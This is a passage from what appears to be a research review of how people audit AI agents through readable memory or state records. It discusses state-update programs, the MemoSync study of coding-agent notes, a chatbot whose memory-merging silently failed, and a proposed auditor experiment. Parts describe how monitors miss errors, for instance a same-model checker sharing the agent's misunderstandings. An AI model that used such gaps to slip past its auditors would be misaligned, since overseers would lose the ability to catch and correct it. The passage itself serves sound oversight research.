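 "searched": ["shelf 1", "sinkbasin 1", "countertop 1"],
 "frontier": []}
```

The agent goes to the coffee machine. Its owner had wanted it to use a better mug, which was in the cabinet, and asks why it didn't look there. Here are five possible explanations for the move:

| Possible explanation | What the record shows |
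|---|---|
| It remembered the unsearched cabinet and decided to skip it | Ruled out, because the cabinet was no longer in the state |
| It wanted to stay away from the vase on the shelf | Ruled out, because the vase was never in the state |
| It followed the "place" entry | Possible |
| It was holding a mug, and the instruction mentioned the coffee machine | Possible |
| It had learned in training that mugs usually go in coffee machines | Possible |

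The auditor can check the first two by imagining a kitchen with no cabinet and an empty shelf. If the agent had searched the same places in the same order there, the program would have produced the same state. The agent would have been just as likely to go to the coffee machine, so neither the cabinet nor the vase can explain the move.

The same argument doesn't work for a full-history agent, because its input would still contain the opening description, which lists the cabinet, and the message about the vase. Both might have had no effect on its action, but the auditor would need an experiment to find out.

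There are limits to what the auditor can conclude. The cabinet was still on the list when the agent chose to go to the countertop, so it may have influenced that choice. The agent could also guess that a kitchen has cabinets, even without a record of this one. The state can also preserve information indirectly. For example, it doesn't list the agent's earlier locations, but the order of the searched places reveals its route. The argument also fails if the agent had another source of information, such as a searchable log.

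An auditor needs experiments to choose between the last three explanations. The auditor could change "place" to "search", or change the destination in both the instruction and the state. If the agent still goes to the coffee machine in both tests, a habit from training becomes more likely. But more than one explanation may be true, and each may be enough on its own to produce the same move.

The record can show where to look for the cause of an action even when it can't identify the cause. Suppose an agent in the file system tries to move a locked file. If its state listed the file as unlocked, the developer should find the line of code that wrote the entry. If the state correctly listed the file as locked, the agent had the information and misused it. The record needs no correction in that case, so the developer has to change the model or its prompt, or block the command.

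## Whether people can read the state and catch errors with it

A state record helps an audit only if someone reads it and notices when an entry is wrong. Chittepu and colleagues call their programs "directly inspectable" but report no test with human readers. The closest evidence comes from studies of people using other kinds of readable memory and simple predictive models.

### A short state can come from a long program

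At least one other task type besides Heat & Place has a short state that needs a long program. The table lists all ten programs by length, not counting blank lines and comments.

| Task type | Lines of code | Possible fields | Change in the agent's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat & Place | 428 | 18 | −69% |
| Cool & Place | 358 | 18 | −70% |
| Clean & Place | 297 | 15 | −53% |
| Lifespan | 283 | 10 | −48% |
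| Pick & Place | 278 | 11 | −71% |
| Classification | 210 | 12 | −57% |
| Look in Light | 174 | 11 | −17% |
| Genetics | 165 | 15 | −38% |
| Forces | 18 | 1 | +5% |
| Two Objects | 10 | 1 | −7% |

The programs that condense the history most tend to have the most code. For Heat & Place, an auditor can read a few entries to see what the agent had recorded at some step, but has to trace them through 428 lines of code to find out whether they could be wrong.

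Verifying a single word in the state can require checking several other values. In Cool & Place, the entry for the phase of the task depends on six: the target object, its location, what the agent is holding, the change the task requires, the object's current condition and its destination. To verify that "place" is the right phase, an auditor has to check how the program set all six.

The Two Objects program is easy to read, but its only field is a log of recent steps, and the auditor has to work out from that log whether the agent has delivered the first object. The number of fields is therefore a poor measure of how hard a state is to read.

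An auditor has to read each version of a program only once, however many runs they check. Reading 428 lines may be worthwhile for a company that runs the same task thousands of times, but not for someone investigating a single incident. Reading the program also takes a programmer, whereas most people could read the state if its labels were clear. The software could show auditors longer labels than the agent sees, without using more of the agent's tokens. For example, it could display the Lifespan program's "is" as "stage at last inspection".

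### What shrinking a network's memory did to its meaning

Researchers had already tried to make an agent's memory readable by making it small. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied neural networks that play Atari games. These networks carry a list of 32 numbers from step to step as their memory, and none of the numbers has a defined meaning. The researchers turned this memory into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states, an action for each state, and rules for which observation leads to which state. They did this in five steps:

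1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each image.
2. Train small extra networks to compress these records into codes made up only of −1, 0 and 1, and to rebuild the original numbers from the codes.
3. Insert the extra networks into the game-playing network, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the codes. If it now plays worse, train it further to match the original.
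4. Run it again, count each distinct memory code as a state, and note which observations lead from one state to another.
5. Use a standard algorithm to merge states wherever this leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged.

One network played Pong perfectly, with a score of 21. Merging reduced its machine from 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations without changing the score. In the smaller machine, each observation determined the next state regardless of what had come before, which showed that the network didn't need its memory. But Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the states and observations meant in any of the Atari games.

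Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging a machine's states made them harder to understand, because the algorithm preserves what the machine does but ignores what its states mean to a person. For example, some very different moments in a game of Pong all led to the same state in the merged machine.

They therefore kept the large machine and simplified only the diagram, for example by drawing a sequence of steps with no alternatives as a single arrow. This left the points where an observation affects what the machine does next. Pong had one such point, at the start of each round, when the network entered one of three loops.

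The network chose between loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The choice had no strategic purpose, since the network still scored 21 when Danesh and colleagues removed all but one of the loops. A tool that highlights the most influential parts of an image marked the ball and the tips of the paddles. That looks like sensible play, so someone who had seen only the highlighted image could easily have given a convincing but wrong explanation of how the network played.

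State-update programs are much easier to interpret than these codes because their entries are named. But their search also rewards small states, so it can merge situations that an auditor would want to distinguish. In the mug task, for example, the list of places to search is empty whether the agent has looked everywhere or stopped after finding a mug.

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have rarely tested their explanations on people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers. It also warns that asking people whether an explanation seems useful doesn't show that it is useful or accurate.

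### What programmers know about their agents' notes

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well people know what is in a coding agent's memory. The agents kept notes between sessions, such as a rule that prices are stored in whole cents. The researchers first interviewed 12 developers, many of whom kept such notes in a text file. Eleven said that as these files grew, they rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent was following. One developer opened the list of memories that the coding agent Codex had saved and found over a thousand lines.

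The researchers then had 132 people build two rental websites with a coding agent, in two sessions per website. They divided the participants into three groups of 44:

- **Auto:** The agent managed its own notes. Participants could read a model-written summary of them and ask for changes.
- **Static:** Participants and the agent shared a text file that both could edit.
- **MemoSync:** The system asked participants to approve new notes, showed them which notes the agent would use for each request, and reported afterwards whether the agent had followed them.

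After each session, participants saw every note the agent had stored and rated each one on three scales from 1 to 5. They rated how closely the note matched what they wanted stored (memory alignment), how completely and accurately they believed the agent remembered it (monitoring accuracy), and how far they thought the agent had applied it. The researchers compared the last rating with one that GPT-5.6 Sol gave after examining the finished code.

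| Measure | MemoSync | Auto | Static | Effect size against Auto | Effect size against Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alignment | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Monitoring accuracy | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Average error in judging whether notes were applied, in points | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.52 | −0.56 |
| Quality of the websites | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 0.68 | 0.49 |

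The effect sizes come from comparing every MemoSync participant with every participant in the other group. An effect size of zero would mean no difference, and 0.71 means the MemoSync participant scored higher in about 85% of these pairs. All differences in the table are statistically significant.

The first two rows cover only the notes' content. Participants also chose whether each note should apply to one session, one project or all their work, and said which they thought the agent had chosen. When the scores included these answers, MemoSync still did better than the text file on both measures, with effect sizes of 0.39 for alignment and 0.40 for monitoring accuracy. Its lead over the automatic notes was no longer significant on either measure.

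The most important result for auditing is that participants with the text file knew the least about what the agent remembered, even though they could open the complete file at any time. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could require agents' memory to be open to inspection and editing. A text file like this one would seem to meet that requirement even if nobody read it.

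MemoSync participants looked at the notes far more often, averaging 70 monitoring actions each, compared with 7 for Auto and 9 for Static. They didn't report a higher workload, perhaps because the system put the relevant notes in front of them. But MemoSync differed from the other conditions in many ways, so the study can't show which feature helped.

Automatic summaries also gave people a better idea of the agent's memory than the text file did, but they led to worse websites. Zhang and colleagues think the summaries left out details that the agent could have reused. The shortest version of a memory may therefore work better for human readers than for the agent. MemoSync lets developers review short summaries, which link to fuller notes that the agent can load.

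### What the study didn't measure

Monitoring accuracy is a weak measure of whether people can catch errors in the agent's memory. Apart from a fake note included as an attention check, the agent had stored every note in the questionnaire, so the right answer was always 5, and someone who trusted the agent completely would have got a perfect score. The questionnaire didn't test whether people could spot a plausible false note, so the results show that MemoSync helped people know what the agent remembered, but not that it helped them catch errors.

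The study also tested notes in ordinary language rather than state-update programs, so participants did not have to read code or follow a state that changed at every step. The notes held project preferences and rules, which a developer can judge from their own intentions. But to judge a state entry such as "potato 1: hot", an auditor has to know what happened in the run.

### When a model does the checking

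MemoSync comes closer to catching errors, because it reports whether the agent followed its notes. After each request, a separate branch of the conversation compares what the agent did with each note it received and gives the note one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect.

In the paper's example, a note requires prices in whole cents, but the agent enters an order for $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250. The check reports the violation and shows where it happened. Nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working, came back to find that it had ignored a note, and said they would have missed this before.

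However, a language model makes this check. In the experiment, the check used DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same model as the agent, so it could have shared the agent's misunderstandings. The researchers used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to measure whether notes had been applied, and it matched human labels for 97.5% of 200 notes. That figure doesn't measure the reliability of the reports that participants saw.

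The verdict "shaped" is also harder to justify than "violated". A wrong price is visible in the code, but only running the agent with and without the note could show that the note changed its behaviour. Users may not question the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss problems that the aids don't flag.

### A fault that the stored entries didn't reveal

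Memory can look normal to its users even when the code that updates it is broken. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe Lita, a companion chatbot that nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita was supposed to merge each new observation about a user with similar earlier ones and become more confident in it. To compare two observations, the code split them into words at the spaces, but they were in Japanese, written without spaces. As a result, merging never worked in two of the three layers of memory, and Lita discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits and interests.

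Users could list what Lita had stored about them, but not what it had discarded or failed to merge. On average, they rated its ability to remember earlier conversations 66.7% of the way up the scale, which was reasonable because that ability depended on the layer that worked. The developers had the source code all along but didn't find the fault until an audit about four months after the study.

This is only one small deployment, but the fault resembles the earlier failure to match the phrase "In it, you see a mug 1". In both cases, the code contains a sensible-looking rule that never matches the text it receives. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers report whether such mechanisms run instead of assuming that they do. For a state-update program, this could mean counting how often each text pattern matches and checking any pattern that hasn't matched once in a thousand runs.

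### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Even people who understand how a system works can miss its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible.

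People were better at predicting a model's output when they could see how the model worked and it used few inputs. But this didn't make them more likely to follow its predictions when they should have. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes when they could see how it worked, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These were simple predictive models, so the results may not hold for an agent's state. But they are a reason to test error detection directly, because an auditor who can predict exactly what a state-update program will write next may still fail to notice that the entry is false.

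### A study that would test auditors directly

A direct test would give auditors the same errors in different formats. Researchers could take 24 runs of household tasks, half from Heat & Place and half from Two Objects, and plant one error in each of 12 runs. In some of these 12, the agent's memory would contain a false fact, such as a cold potato recorded as hot. In others, the memory would lack something the agent had seen. In the rest, the memory would be correct but the agent would act wrongly.

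One group would read full logs, another model-written summaries, and a third program states. The agent's actions would be the same in all three versions, and any false or missing fact would be the same in the summary and the state. A full log can't contain the false entry, because it records only what the agent did and saw. All participants would therefore report whether the agent acted on something untrue, overlooked something it had seen, or made a mistake despite having the right information, and at which step.

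Two more groups could get both the states and the full log, and one of them could also get the program's code. Comparing these two groups would show whether readable code helps people find errors.

The researchers should count false alarms as well as errors found, because an auditor who flags every run will find every error. Suppose one auditor flags 11 of the 12 faulty runs and 8 of the 12 sound ones, while another flags 9 faulty runs and 1 sound one. If 5% of real runs contain an error, 1,000 runs will include 50 faulty ones. At the same rates, the first auditor would flag about 46 of those and 633 sound runs, so only 7% of the warnings would be right. The second would flag about 38 faulty runs and 79 sound ones, so 32% would be right.

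Studies also need to measure time carefully, because auditors read the code once but read new states for every run. If the code takes an hour to read and then saves three minutes per run, auditors make up that hour after 20 runs. A study could also ask participants to predict what the program will record next, to check whether those who understand it best find the most errors.

The study would probably need more than 111 programmers, since it would compare five groups and Zhang and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 111 participants to compare three.

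The researchers should also report results separately for each type of error, because people who see only the states and actions would probably be good at spotting a wrong action when the state is right, but bad at spotting a false state.
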